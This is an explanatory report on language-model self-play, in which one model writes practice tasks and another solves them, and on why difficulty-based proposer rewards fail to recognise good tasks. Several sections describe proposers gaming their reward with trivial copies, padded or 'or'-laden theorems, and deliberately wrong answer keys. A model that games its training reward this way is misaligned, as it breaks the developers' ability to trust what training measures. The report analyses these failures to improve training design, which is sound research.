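# Grounding and degenerate tasks in language-model self-play

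## How a language model sets and solves its own tasks

Self-play trains a machine-learning system on practice that the system generates for itself. It became famous through board games such as Go, where a program improves by playing against earlier versions of itself. Since the mid-2020s, researchers have applied the idea to large language models. A model writes a task, the same model or a copy of it tries to solve the task, and training on the results is meant to improve both the writing and the solving of tasks.

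Self-play is attractive because it offers a supply of practice tasks that does not run out. Models usually learn to reason through reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, and people have to write or collect those questions. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes self-play as replacing the human question set with a task-writing model, while the environment and the checker stay outside the model. In several well-known systems, however, the model also does the checking, and much of what goes wrong depends on which parts stay outside it.

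### The loop

The *proposer* is the model, or a role played by a model, that writes the tasks. Some papers call it the challenger, questioner, conjecturer or generator. The *solver*, called the reasoner or executor in some papers, attempts the tasks.

In each round, the proposer writes a task, and the system obtains an *answer key*, the answer it will use to mark the solver's attempts. The solver makes several separate attempts, often eight or ten, and earns a reward for each one that matches the key. The share of attempts that match is the task's *pass rate*, which determines the proposer's reward. The proposer earns little or nothing for a task the solver always or never gets right, and more for a task in between. This is because, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, rewarding the proposer only when the solver fails pushes it toward unsolvable noise, while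 rewarding it only when the solver succeeds encourages trivial tasks.

Reinforcement learning then uses the rewards to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that well-rewarded outputs become more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a common variant that judges each attempt only by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt earns the same reward.

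Some systems use one set of weights for both the proposer and the solver, while others train two copies in turn. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies the loop to long tasks in an interactive environment. It holds the solver fixed while the proposer learns, then trains the solver on the resulting pool of tasks. The proposer scores zero for tasks that are malformed or whose completion cannot be verified, and the solver never trains on those tasks. A rule that decides which tasks may enter the training data is called a *gate*. It is separate from the reward, which is given for tasks that have passed the gate.

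### One task in Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built the system that many later papers use as a point of comparison. One model plays both roles, and every task concerns a short Python program. A program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input form a triplet, and each of the three task types hides a different part of it:

- Predict the output. The solver sees the program and the input.
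- Find an input. The solver sees the program and the output, and any input that produces this output counts as correct.
- Write the program. The solver sees some input-output pairs and a short message from the proposer, and its program must also reproduce pairs that it has not seen.

Zhao and colleagues wrote only one task by hand, a function that returns its input unchanged, and they note that the model could have started without it. The model then fills a store with its own tasks. When it proposes a new program, its prompt contains six earlier programs and a request for one that is different and difficult.

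In one task that Zhao and colleagues print, the proposer writes a function that takes a list of whole numbers and a target, and returns every pair in the list whose product equals the target. The proposer also writes an input, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 10 and the target 10, but not the answer. The Python interpreter runs the function on this input and returns a single pair, (2, 5), which becomes the answer key. To be accepted, the program must also run without error, avoid certain modules and return the same output twice.

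The solver then receives the function and the input. In the attempt printed in the paper, it checks all ten possible pairs, finds that only 2 × 5 makes 10, and answers correctly. The system samples eight attempts to set the proposer's reward. In Absolute Zero, this reward is one minus the pass rate, or zero if the pass rate is 0 or 1. The paper gives no pass rate for this task, but if six of the eight attempts were correct, the pass rate would be 0.75 and the reward would be 0.25.

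The same triplet is a much poorer exercise when used as a find-an-input task. The solver sees the function and the output (2, 5) and only has to multiply the two numbers. The list 2, 5 with the target 10 is a correct answer, even though the proposer's own list was longer. The interpreter verifies both versions equally well. For the third task type, the proposer would receive the stored program and write ten inputs and a message, and the interpreter would compute the ten outputs. The solver would see five of the input-output pairs and have to write a program that gets the other five right.

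In its training update, Absolute Zero compares each reward with the average for its role and task type, six averages in all, whereas the standard method uses a separate average for each question. A valid task is stored even if the proposer received no reward for it, so a worthless program can still be used later as an example in a prompt or to fill out a training batch.

The loop produces better models, at least at the sizes researchers have tried. After training with a 500-step budget, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Coder raised its average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. None of those benchmarks supplied training tasks. It is less clear how much the proposer's learning contributed. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and trained only the solver, guiding the proposer with just its prompt, the average was 45.4, compared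 with 46.8 when they trained both roles. They suspect that the two roles may interfere with each other because they share weights, but they did not test this.

### Where the answer key comes from

In Absolute Zero, the answer key comes from running code. The rules of Python, which are external to the model, determine the correct output for a given program and input. Proof checkers give the same kind of assurance for mathematics. *CompassPlay* (2026) includes self-play on theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step. The checker has no stored answer and accepts or rejects whatever proof the solver submits.

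Even when a computer runs the code, the answer key can still come from the model. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a proposer wrote programming problems, each with five unit tests that compare a program's result with an expected one. A computer ran the tests, but the proposer supplied the expected results, so a correct solution would fail if the proposer got an expected result wrong.

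A second source of answer keys is a vote among the solver's own answers. For arithmetic and algebra, Chen and colleagues sampled several answers from the solver and took the most common one as the key. They did not let the proposer supply the answer because they saw no reason to trust it over the solver, since both roles ran on the same weights and were equally liable to err. A key that the model makes for itself in this way is called a *pseudo-label*. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for mathematics questions in general. It sampled ten answers to each question and kept the question for the solver's training only if between three and seven of them agreed with the most common answer.

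When a vote sets the answer key, the key comes entirely from the model's own answers. People supply a prompt that names the subject, and a fixed rule decides whether two answers match. The pass rate then measures how many answers agree with the most common one, and it can never be zero because at least one answer always matches. Chen and colleagues therefore treated a question as too hard when all the answers differed.

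Voting nevertheless yields gains over short runs. In R-Zero, three rounds of training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.58 to 49.07 on an average of seven mathematics benchmarks. Questions from an untrained proposer raised the score to 44.36, and the first round with a trained proposer raised it to 48.06, so training the proposer helped more than it did for Zhao and colleagues. The gains reported by Chen and colleagues should be read more cautiously. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the 3-billion-parameter model they trained, improved from 44% to 60% on linear equations, but a comparison run that rewarded only the format of the answers reached about 55%. Much of the improvement therefore did not require an answer key, correct or incorrect.

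The third source is a document. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the proposer reads a passage from a collection of web texts, writes a question, and extracts the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question. The text comes from outside the model and contains things the model may not know, but the same model decides what the passage states and which words answer the question. A question counts as valid if it has the right format and a program can parse it.

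*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, a literature survey by Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), found that published self-play studies are concentrated in domains with checkable answers, such as code and mathematics, with few on open-ended work such as creative writing.

### Degenerate tasks

A *degenerate task* is one that earns the proposer a reward but teaches the solver little or nothing of what it is being trained to do.

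- A trivial task demands no new reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues asked for new programs built on top of an older program, the model often just returned the older program's result unchanged.
- An artificially complicated task hides a simple problem under needless steps. One proposal printed in the Absolute Zero paper fills a grid in a zigzag, with comments about reconstructing a jumbled list, yet its output depends only on the length of the list, so any list of twenty items is a correct answer.
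- A leaked task gives the answer away in its wording, options, code or surroundings, as when a variable defined above the function holds the very input that the solver has to find.
- A memorised task is one that the model reproduces, or answers, from its training data: "What is the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100?" calls for no addition from a model that has met 5,050 many times.
- An ill-posed task has no definite answer: "A train leaves at noon and arrives at four. How fast was it going?"
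- A wrongly keyed task is a sound question with a false key, for instance one where three of ten attempts are right and five agree on the same mistake.

The last two are hard to distinguish from real difficulty when the key comes from a vote. Huang and colleagues observe that very low agreement often indicates an ambiguous question or an unreliable key, which is one reason they discard such questions. Many wrong keys still get through. VentureBeat reported that the share of correct keys in R-Zero fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as judged by a stronger model.

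The forms also overlap. Predicting the pair-finding program's output is an ordinary exercise, but finding an input that produces a given output is close to a leaked one, because the output contains most of what the solver needs.

### Three things that grounding can supply

*Grounding* means bringing in information from outside the model's weights. This information can enter at three different points, and a system may have it at one and lack it at the others. The literature uses the word loosely. Liu and colleagues contrast their own system with R-Zero, which they call "ungrounded", and Absolute Zero, which they call "domain-specific grounded". *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) repeats the classification. These labels make grounding sound like a single quantity that systems have more or less of.

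Outside material can supply the *content* of tasks. SPICE uses documents, and *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* uses a few human-written examples in the proposer's prompt. Without such material, the questions reflect what the model absorbed in its original training. Yu and colleagues generated 1,000 queries from each of several models without any starting examples and found that each model had its own spread of topics. Absolute Zero's only outside content is its one seed function and the instructions in its prompts.

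A source outside the model can supply the answer key, as the interpreter does in Absolute Zero. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls this "reward grounding", its term for whatever ties the training signal to reality. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes an optimisation problem as a formula, a program and a story, and the solver has to recover the formula and the program from the story alone. Checks outside the model determine the solver's reward. Even a perfect answer key doesn't show whether the problem was worth setting.

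It can also supply the *goal*, a sample of what the training is meant to achieve, though this is the rarest of the three. For coding tasks, *CompassPlay* keeps a fixed set of outside problems with known solutions and never shows them to the proposer. It computes the direction in which training on a proposed task would move the solver's weights, and rewards the proposer according to how closely that direction matches the one from training on the outside problems. The outside problems therefore affect which tasks are rewarded without supplying text or answers.

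*Ungrounded self-play* therefore refers only to self-play in which the model alone supplies both the tasks and the answer keys. R-Zero fits this definition, but Absolute Zero does not, because only its tasks come from the model alone.

### Why Go is different

Zhao and colleagues place their work in the tradition of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at Go. The rules of Go fix which moves are legal and when a game is over, so neither player can create a defective game. The rules also determine who won. Winning under those rules is exactly the skill that training is meant to improve, so a player that discovers a strange way to win has still become better at Go.

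The proposer invents the tasks and is also rewarded according to how the solver does on them. Python's rules determine what a program returns, but they don't ensure that predicting the output takes any thought, or that the practice carries over to the mathematics problems on which researchers later test the solver. In Go, one player's win is the other's loss, but Zhao and colleagues describe the rewards of their two roles as only mildly opposed, because the proposer also gets nothing for a task the solver cannot solve. The proposer is rewarded when the solver fails some of the time, and those failures may have nothing to do with the solver's reasoning, as when it makes a slip in a long and pointless calculation.

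## Why a difficulty reward cannot recognise a good task

Formulas for the proposer's reward favour different pass rates, but most of them use little information besides the pass rate. Two tasks with the same pass rate earn the same reward, however different they are as exercises.

### Four reward formulas

Write *p* for the pass rate, a number between 0 and 1.

In this notation, Absolute Zero's reward is 1 − *p*, or 0 when *p* is 0 or 1. Zhao and colleagues explain that tasks of moderate difficulty, which the solver occasionally gets right, should earn the most. But the formula favours the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once. With eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875, and a task solved four times earns only 0.5.

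R-Zero's reward for a question is 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the most common one, which serves as the answer key. The reward rises linearly to 1 when half the answers agree, then falls to 0 when they all do. R-Zero then subtracts a repetition penalty, equal to the share of the batch taken up by similarly worded questions, and sets any negative result to zero.

A threshold reward is simpler. For mathematics questions, Chen and colleagues give the proposer 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and 0 otherwise.

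SPICE calculates its difficulty reward as exp(−(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02), where Var is the variance of the marks, with 1 for an attempt that matches the key and 0 for one that doesn't. If *p* is the share of attempts that match, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when *p* is one half. The reward is 1 at an even split and falls on both sides, slowly at first. A question that the solver always or never gets right still receives about 0.04, while a malformed question gets −0.1.

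The table applies the published formulas to eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty. The values were calculated for this report. The threshold column uses the SPICE paper's version, which gives 0 only when all attempts fail or all succeed.

| Matches in 8 attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Threshold | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 |
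| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

However, a proposer can't guarantee exactly one success in eight, because the number of successes varies between sets of attempts even when each attempt has the same chance *q* of succeeding. Under the Absolute Zero formula, the average reward is therefore (1 − *q*) − (1 − *q*)⁸. The subtracted term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, since the special rule gives a pass rate of 0 no reward instead of the maximum. The average reward peaks at about 0.65 when *q* is about 26%. Again by this report's own arithmetic, Absolute Zero favours tasks that the solver gets right roughly a quarter of the time, while R-Zero and SPICE favour tasks it gets right half the time.

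### Why a pass rate near one half is attractive

An even split between successes and failures gives the strongest signal because training compares each of the solver's attempts with the group average. If four of eight attempts succeed, the average mark is 0.5, so each success is 0.5 above it and each failure 0.5 below. If only one succeeds, that success is 0.875 above the average and each of the seven failures is 0.125 below. The squares of these differences add up to 2 in the first case and 0.875 in the second. The standard training method also divides each difference by the spread of the group's marks, which narrows the gap between an even and an uneven split.

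*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that most existing methods learn nothing from questions the model always fails or always solves. This is a problem when training on a fixed set of questions, because the useful part of the set shrinks as the model improves, as *Frontier Learning* points out. A proposer that keeps writing tasks of medium difficulty would solve this problem.

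Huang and colleagues add a theoretical argument for one half. They cite earlier work on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current solver and an optimal one, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. According to that work, the divergence is at least *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²), where β is a fixed training setting. This lower bound is highest when *p* is one half, so questions with an even split should leave the solver the most to learn.

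The argument has two gaps. First, a lower bound that peaks at one half doesn't show that the distance itself peaks there, since a harder question could have a smaller bound but a larger distance. The second gap matters more for task quality. An optimal solver in this argument is one that earns the highest reward, and R-Zero rewards the solver for matching its own most common answer. The bound is therefore on how far the solver is from always giving that answer, and it has no term for whether the answer is right or whether the question has a right answer.

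### One pass rate, four different tasks

Suppose a SPICE proposer writes four questions, and the solver matches the answer key on four of eight attempts at each. This example and the calculations that follow are original to this report.

- "In how many ways can three couples sit at a round table with no one next to their partner, counting rotations as the same?" The answer is 32. In half its attempts the solver sets up the count correctly, and in the other half it subtracts some arrangements twice.
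- "How many natural numbers are smaller than 10?" The answer is 9 or 10, depending on whether zero counts as a natural number. The key is 9, and the solver's attempts divide evenly between the two conventions.
- "In what year did this village's railway station open?" The solver half remembers two dates and wavers between them.
- "What is 48,317 × 90,264?" The solver knows the method perfectly well, but drops a digit in half of its attempts.

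Each of the four questions has a variance of 0.25 and earns the full reward of 1. Changing the formula wouldn't separate them, since they would all earn 0.5 in Absolute Zero and 1 under a threshold.

The pass rate measures the solver's uncertainty but not its cause. Only the seating problem gives the solver a chance to strengthen reasoning that it can already sometimes follow. Training on the second question teaches it a convention. Training on the third may teach it one date, but that won't help it answer the same question about another village's station.

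Whether the multiplication is a degenerate task depends on what the training is for. It is probably a waste of effort as practice for planning a proof. But Chen and colleagues wanted their model to get better at arithmetic, and they tested it on three-digit multiplication, where self-play raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 79.1% to 94.8%. A hard multiplication is the right kind of question for that purpose. The pass rate would have been the same for either purpose, because the formula does not take the goal as an input.

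Even in arithmetic, it can be hard to tell why solvers disagree, as one of the questions printed by Chen and colleagues shows. At the start of training, the proposer wrote 563 + 247 − 189. By step 20 it was writing 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. Chen and colleagues present this change as evidence that the questions became more challenging, and the later expression does take more steps. But its value is about 235.69, not a whole number, so two solvers who both work it out correctly could round it differently, and a vote may count that disagreement as difficulty.

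The proposer can also earn a good reward when the solver is only guessing. If a question has four options and the solver knows nothing about the subject, it picks at random. The most likely result, two matches in eight attempts, earns 0.82 under the SPICE formula, and the average over the binomial distribution of matches is about 0.68. A task on which the solver has a real even chance averages about 0.91 rather than 1, because eight attempts often split unevenly. This is the best average the proposer can get, and the blind guess earns only about a quarter less. If two of the four options are absurd, the solver can rule them out and guess between the other two, which raises the average to 0.91.

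Liu and colleagues try to prevent such questions by prompting the proposer to solve its own multiple-choice question as a student would, and to redesign the wrong options if a student could eliminate two or more without full understanding. But the reward does not measure whether the proposer followed these instructions. A question with two absurd options gets the same reward as one with four plausible options if the solver matches the answer key equally often on both.

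A mistake in the answer key can even raise the proposer's reward. In the programming tasks of Chen and colleagues, the proposer earns 1 if the solver's program passes some of its five unit tests but not all. Suppose the problem is easy and the solver writes a correct program. If all five tests are right, the program passes them all and the proposer earns nothing. If the proposer gets one expected result wrong, the same program passes only four and the proposer earns the full reward. The solver loses a fifth of its reward even though its program is correct.

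The pass rate provides some evidence of quality. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's gate, which admits only questions with middling agreement, Qwen3-4B-Base's average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 and its general reasoning score fell from 31.15 to 26.69. They attribute the loss partly to the ambiguous and ill-posed questions that the gate had kept out. The gate is much less effective when a question has two defensible readings. The answers then cluster around two values, and the question passes the gate because agreement is near one half, where the uncertainty reward is highest.

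Other things being equal, a proposer trained on difficulty alone should also drift toward tasks the solver cannot learn. If the solver learns to count seating arrangements, its pass rate on such problems rises above one half and the proposer earns less for writing them. But questions about obscure stations keep earning a reward, because learning one date doesn't help the solver with the next. How far the proposer drifts depends on the subject, the prompt and the length of training, so it can't be predicted from the formula alone.

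### What a comparison of rewards can show

Liu and colleagues compared the four reward formulas using Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 11 mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks, which was 35.8 before training. Their standard training run lasted 640 iterations.

| Proposer reward | Overall average |
| --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 |
| Threshold | 41.4 |
| R-Zero | 43.6 |
| SPICE variance reward | 44.9 |

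Concentrating the reward around an even split of successes and failures seems to improve learning. The threshold formula gives the same reward to a task solved once in eight attempts as to one solved four times, and it does worse than both formulas that peak at a success rate of one half. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning works best when the solver has a balanced success rate, and the middle two rows of the table fit that conclusion.

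The top row is harder to interpret. Its scores match those of the complete Absolute Zero system, which uses no documents, to the decimal on all 11 benchmarks. If the row repeats those results, the 4.2-point gap between the first and last rows reflects changes in task type, answer key and source material as well as in reward. The paper also reports only one score per formula, with no range over repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 1.3-point gap between the R-Zero and SPICE formulas is.

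The published SPICE formula marks each of the solver's answers as a match or a miss and takes the variance of those marks, so four misses with the same wrong answer count the same as four misses with four different wrong answers. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' suggestion that their formula does better than R-Zero's because it captures the full spread of the solver's answers, whereas R-Zero's measures agreement with a single answer. The two formulas differ instead in the shape of their curves. Three matches in eight earn 0.99 under the SPICE formula and 0.75 under R-Zero's.

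The comparison can't show that any of the four rewards picks out good tasks. All four are functions of the pass rate, so the experiment compares four ways of rewarding difficulty. A higher benchmark score could come from better questions, or from the same mixture of good and bad questions at a more useful level of difficulty. Someone would have to examine the questions each reward produced to tell which happened, and the comparison reports no such examination.

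### Rewarding measured improvement

Zhao and colleagues define the ideal proposer reward as the solver's expected improvement after training on a task, and they use the pass rate to estimate it. An obvious response to the objections above is to measure the improvement directly.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built a system called SOAR that does this. Its proposer and solver, which they call teacher and student, both start as copies of the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The researchers took problems from three collections of competition mathematics (MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench) and kept only those that this model failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of each collection for training and half for testing. Reinforcement learning on such problems alone teaches the model little, because almost every attempt scores zero.

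A round of training works as follows.

1. The proposer writes several sets of 64 questions, each question with its own answer. It never sees the hard problems.
2. A copy of the solver trains on one set for ten updates, using eight questions at a time.
3. The trained copy attempts a sample of 64 real problems from the training half, and so does the solver as it was before.
4. The difference between their accuracies becomes the reward for the set, averaged over several repeat trainings to reduce noise.
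5. The solver returns to its earlier weights, and the next round begins.

If the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, or one percentage point, the solver trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. Later sets must then improve on this stronger solver.

This reward distinguishes the tasks in the earlier example far better than a pass rate could. Each of 64 questions about village railway stations might have a pass rate of one half, but training on them is unlikely to help with competition mathematics, so the set should earn almost no reward. The real problems supply the goal, and their trusted answers make the measurement possible. The proposer still writes the new questions and their answer keys without any check.

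SOAR's questions quadrupled the share of held-out MATH problems that the solver got right in a single attempt and doubled the share it got right at least once in 32 attempts. On HARP, the first share doubled and the second rose by half. The starting shares were very low, since the model had failed every problem 128 times. On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues report that the 32-attempt share was 9.3 percentage points higher on MATH and 4.2 points higher on HARP than with training on the hard problems alone. Questions written for one collection also helped the solver on collections that were not used in the reward.

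Sundaram and colleagues found that rewarding proposers for measured improvement worked better than using rewards internal to the loop, like those in earlier self-play systems. The internal rewards tended to make training unstable and the questions less varied. This is more direct evidence against the difficulty reward than the SPICE comparison, because the improvement reward depends on something other than the pass rate. However, the result covers only one small model and one subject.

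Their analysis of the questions found that whether a question was well posed and suitably structured mattered more than whether the proposer's answer was correct. Question sets could help the solver even when most of their answers were wrong. So a sound question with a wrong answer isn't always degenerate, at least in the sense of teaching nothing useful. The short exposure may partly explain this. The improved solvers had trained on at most 256 synthetic questions, and when Sundaram and colleagues tested the questions on a fresh solver, they also trained it on the real problems with correct answers. The result doesn't show that wrong answers are harmless in a system like R-Zero, which trains on its own wrong answers round after round.

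Measured improvement is also a poor way to judge a single task, because every question in a set receives the same reward. A question about a railway station is rewarded as much as the 63 useful problems in its set. The measurement is also coarse, since one more correct answer among 64 real problems changes the accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. This exceeds the threshold for adopting a new solver, which is why the repeat trainings are necessary.

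Those repetitions take a lot of compute. Measuring a pass rate requires only a handful of attempts at each task, while SOAR has to train a solver on every set it evaluates. Sundaram and colleagues capped training at 200 rounds because of the compute required, and their whole study took more than 600 runs. Even if each round compared only two sets and trained on them once each, 200 rounds would require 400 solver trainings to select a few hundred questions. Nobody has shown that the method remains practical for a much larger model, where each training would take far more compute.

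Another test uses less compute because it doesn't change any weights. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) breaks a hard problem into smaller ones, places them and their worked solutions in a model's prompt, and checks whether the model then solves the original more often. The smaller problems count as useful if at least one of the tested models improves. The system measures difficulty separately, screening its final training problems by pass rate for the model to be trained, even if they passed the usefulness test. However, a worked solution that helps a model while in the prompt may leave no lasting skill after training.

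Both methods also need a target problem to measure the help against. SOAR needs a set of real problems with trusted answers, which ungrounded self-play by definition lacks.

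## Trivial tasks and artificially complicated ones

Absolute Zero has a reputation for drifting toward trivial tasks, even though its proposer earns nothing for a task the solver always gets right. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one that built SPICE) write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the proposer "tends to generate trivial identity-like problems", meaning functions such as f(x) = x that return their input. The claim is based on a real but much narrower observation.

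### The source of the identity-function report

Zhao and colleagues end their paper with ideas that did not help much. In one, about half of the requests for a new program required the model to build on one to three older programs drawn at random from the store. New programs would inherit the difficulty of their parts, so the tasks should have become harder as training went on. The system discarded any new program that did not use all the older ones supplied. The model often met this rule by calling an older program g and returning its result, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). Zhao and colleagues saw no significant benefit from this variant and dropped it.

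They report the habit only for this variant, not for the system behind their main results. That system does contain an identity function, but the researchers wrote it as the seed program. Liu and colleagues also ran their own self-play on Absolute Zero's three task types and describe a decline in the solver and a "collapse of the problem patterns". Such a collapse could take many forms besides identity functions.

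A solver will almost always predict the output of f(x) = x, so the proposer earns nothing for it. But a program that returns g(x) is exactly as hard as g. If the solver gets g right in half its attempts, it should get the copy right about as often, and the proposer earns 0.5 for a program that adds nothing. The copy also passes the system's checks, because g already has. The pass rate can't reveal the duplication, because it only measures difficulty. Zhao and colleagues suggest running both programs and penalising the proposer when the outputs agree, but they left this to future work. A program that returned g(x) + 1 would avoid the penalty.

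### When a difficulty reward keeps trivial tasks out

The reward usually works as intended. The identity function gets a reward of 0 and a program of moderate difficulty gets more, so training makes the identity function rarer.

In Absolute Zero, however, a proposal that fails the validity checks earns −1, which is worse than the 0 for a trivial task. Suppose that a proposer's difficult programs reach the formula's best average of about 0.65 when they are valid, but that 40% of them fail the checks. Their overall average is then 0.6 × 0.65 − 0.4, or −0.01, so the proposer would do slightly better by writing identity functions. When many proposals in a batch are invalid, a trivial program can also score above the average for its type, and training then makes it more likely. The danger should be greatest for small models early in training, when they write the most faulty code.

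Trivial tasks can also affect the solver more in Absolute Zero than elsewhere. Absolute Zero compares each answer's score with the average over all tasks of the same type, so a correct answer to an easy task still scores above average and training reinforces it. It also reuses old tasks, and one that was hard a hundred steps ago may now be trivial. Liu and colleagues argue that the whole supply of tasks becomes trivial if the proposer does not keep pace with the solver.

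A trivial program can earn a difficulty reward if its input is awkward enough. For example, if the program is the identity function and its input is a string of 400 random digits, the solver only has to copy the string. If a small model drops a digit in two of eight attempts, the proposer earns a reward of 0.25, even though all of the difficulty comes from the string's length.

### How padding lowers the pass rate

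Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the solver gets each step right with probability *a*, independently of the others. The solver's chance of finishing without a mistake is *aⁿ*. At 98% reliability per step, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps correctly. If training raises its reliability to 99%, the proposer can restore even odds by lengthening the task to 69 steps, and at 99.5% it needs 138. The proposer can keep lengthening tasks this way without adding any new ideas to them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs* measured this kind of lengthening in R-Zero's questions.

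Nesting has a similar effect. When one function call sits inside another, the solver has to carry each intermediate result to the next level, and an early mistake makes every later result wrong. Superfluous conditions also lower the pass rate, because the solver may try to use them. These complications require no methods that the shorter task didn't, so a solver trained on such tasks may become more careful but won't learn new proof methods.

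Zhao and colleagues tried rewarding complexity directly by adding standard measures of code complexity to the proposer's reward, including the Halstead measure, which counts a program's operators and operands. They also list this among the ideas that did not prove particularly helpful.

Liu and colleagues offer a way to describe what trivial and padded tasks have in common. They consider the shortest description of a training set that a model with limited size and computing time could use. One part of the description is the reusable structure the model has to learn, and the other is whatever remains unpredictable to it. Trivial data contains little of either. Data that is too hard for the model contains little learnable structure and a lot of apparent noise, and a difficulty reward does not separate the two. Liu and colleagues also say that difficulty, as used in training schedules, partly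 reflects how long the search for an answer is and how much work it takes to check. Their measure is not yet an established test of task quality. They note that few researchers have validated it and that learnable structure need not be useful for the task at hand.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

The most detailed evidence about needless complexity comes from formal mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) started with a large collection of problems that software had translated into Lean, and removed those that were easy for existing provers or that a prover could disprove. They drew 5,000 at random from the rest and used a language model to discard those it classified as unprovable. The aim of training was to prove as many of the remaining 3,323 theorems as possible.

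Self-Guided Self-Play starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that already writes Lean proofs. One copy is the solver, another is the proposer, and a third, the *Guide*, judges the proposer's work and stays frozen. Each round has four steps.

1. For every theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a simpler one that should help with it.
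2. The solver makes eight attempts at each real theorem and each new one, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide compares each new theorem with its target and gives it a score.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of theorems with a pass rate of one half or less. The proposer trains on a difficulty reward multiplied by the Guide's score.

The difficulty reward is the same as Absolute Zero's, except that the easiest 30% of the new theorems in a batch also earn nothing.

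The Guide marks relevance from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundant premises as 0 or 1. Its score is relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), which ranges from 0 to 8. A complexity mark of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0. Conclusions get these marks if they join several unrelated alternatives with "or" or hide the main claim in nested logic.

The Guide gives a score of 7 to a new theorem with a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no redundant premises. If two of eight proofs succeed, the reward is 0.75 × 7, or 5.25, before the system rescales rewards within the batch. If the proposer adds a string of unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, the reward falls to 0 at any pass rate. The rubric penalizes irrelevance less than tangled conclusions, so a tidy theorem unrelated to its target can still get a 4 from the Guide.

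Bailey and colleagues developed the rubric by running the system for a long time, reading the theorems it produced, and rewriting the Guide's prompt to penalize the flaws they found. They also had to train the Guide on 2,048 examples written by GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its verdict in the right format only 54.7% of the time. So the "self-guidance" includes a good deal of human judgment and some help from another model.

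The full system ran for about 200 rounds, far longer than most self-play experiments. After 6.3 million generations, it had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover could prove in four attempts each. That comparison is uneven, because the small model had trained on these theorems and the large one had not. Plain reinforcement learning on the same theorems is a fairer baseline, and Bailey and colleagues estimate that the full system would eventually reach a solve rate 7% higher. The full system also proved nearly 10% of the 1,346 theorems that plain reinforcement learning never solved, although it had 8 million generations and the baseline had 4 million.

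### Without the Guide, theorems full of "or"

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with the Guide's score removed and everything else unchanged. At around 4 million generations, the proposer began to write many more theorems that the solver could prove. More than 80% of them now had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the real theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a real one. With the Guide, both figures stayed close to those of the real theorems.

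In one printed pair of examples, both proposers received the same unsolved theorem about the side lengths of a triangle. By round 195, the proposer with the Guide wrote a related theorem that assumed an order among the sides, an assumption needed to prove the original by cases. The other proposer wrote a convoluted statement full of alternatives.

The logic of "or" suggests why this form earns a good difficulty reward. To prove "A or B", it is enough to prove either one. A proposer that puts forward A alone earns nothing if A is false, but each added alternative raises the chance that the statement is provable. The solver still has to find the right alternative or work through cases, and some of its eight attempts will fail, so the theorem is provable but has a middling pass rate. It is also weak, because knowing that A or B or C holds helps less with the target than knowing A.

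The effect on the real theorems was much smaller than the change in form. Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of theorems proved so far and estimated that the share would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, or about 53 theorems.

To test such estimates, they refitted the main run's curve 100 times, each time to a random half of the data. The final level varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so they advise caution about differences smaller than that. A gap of 1.6 points exceeds this threshold, but the threshold is low. If both estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is itself about 1.6 points. Dropping the last 30% of the main run's data also lowers its estimate by 1.6%. Refitting the curve of one run can't show how much a second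 run of the same system would differ.

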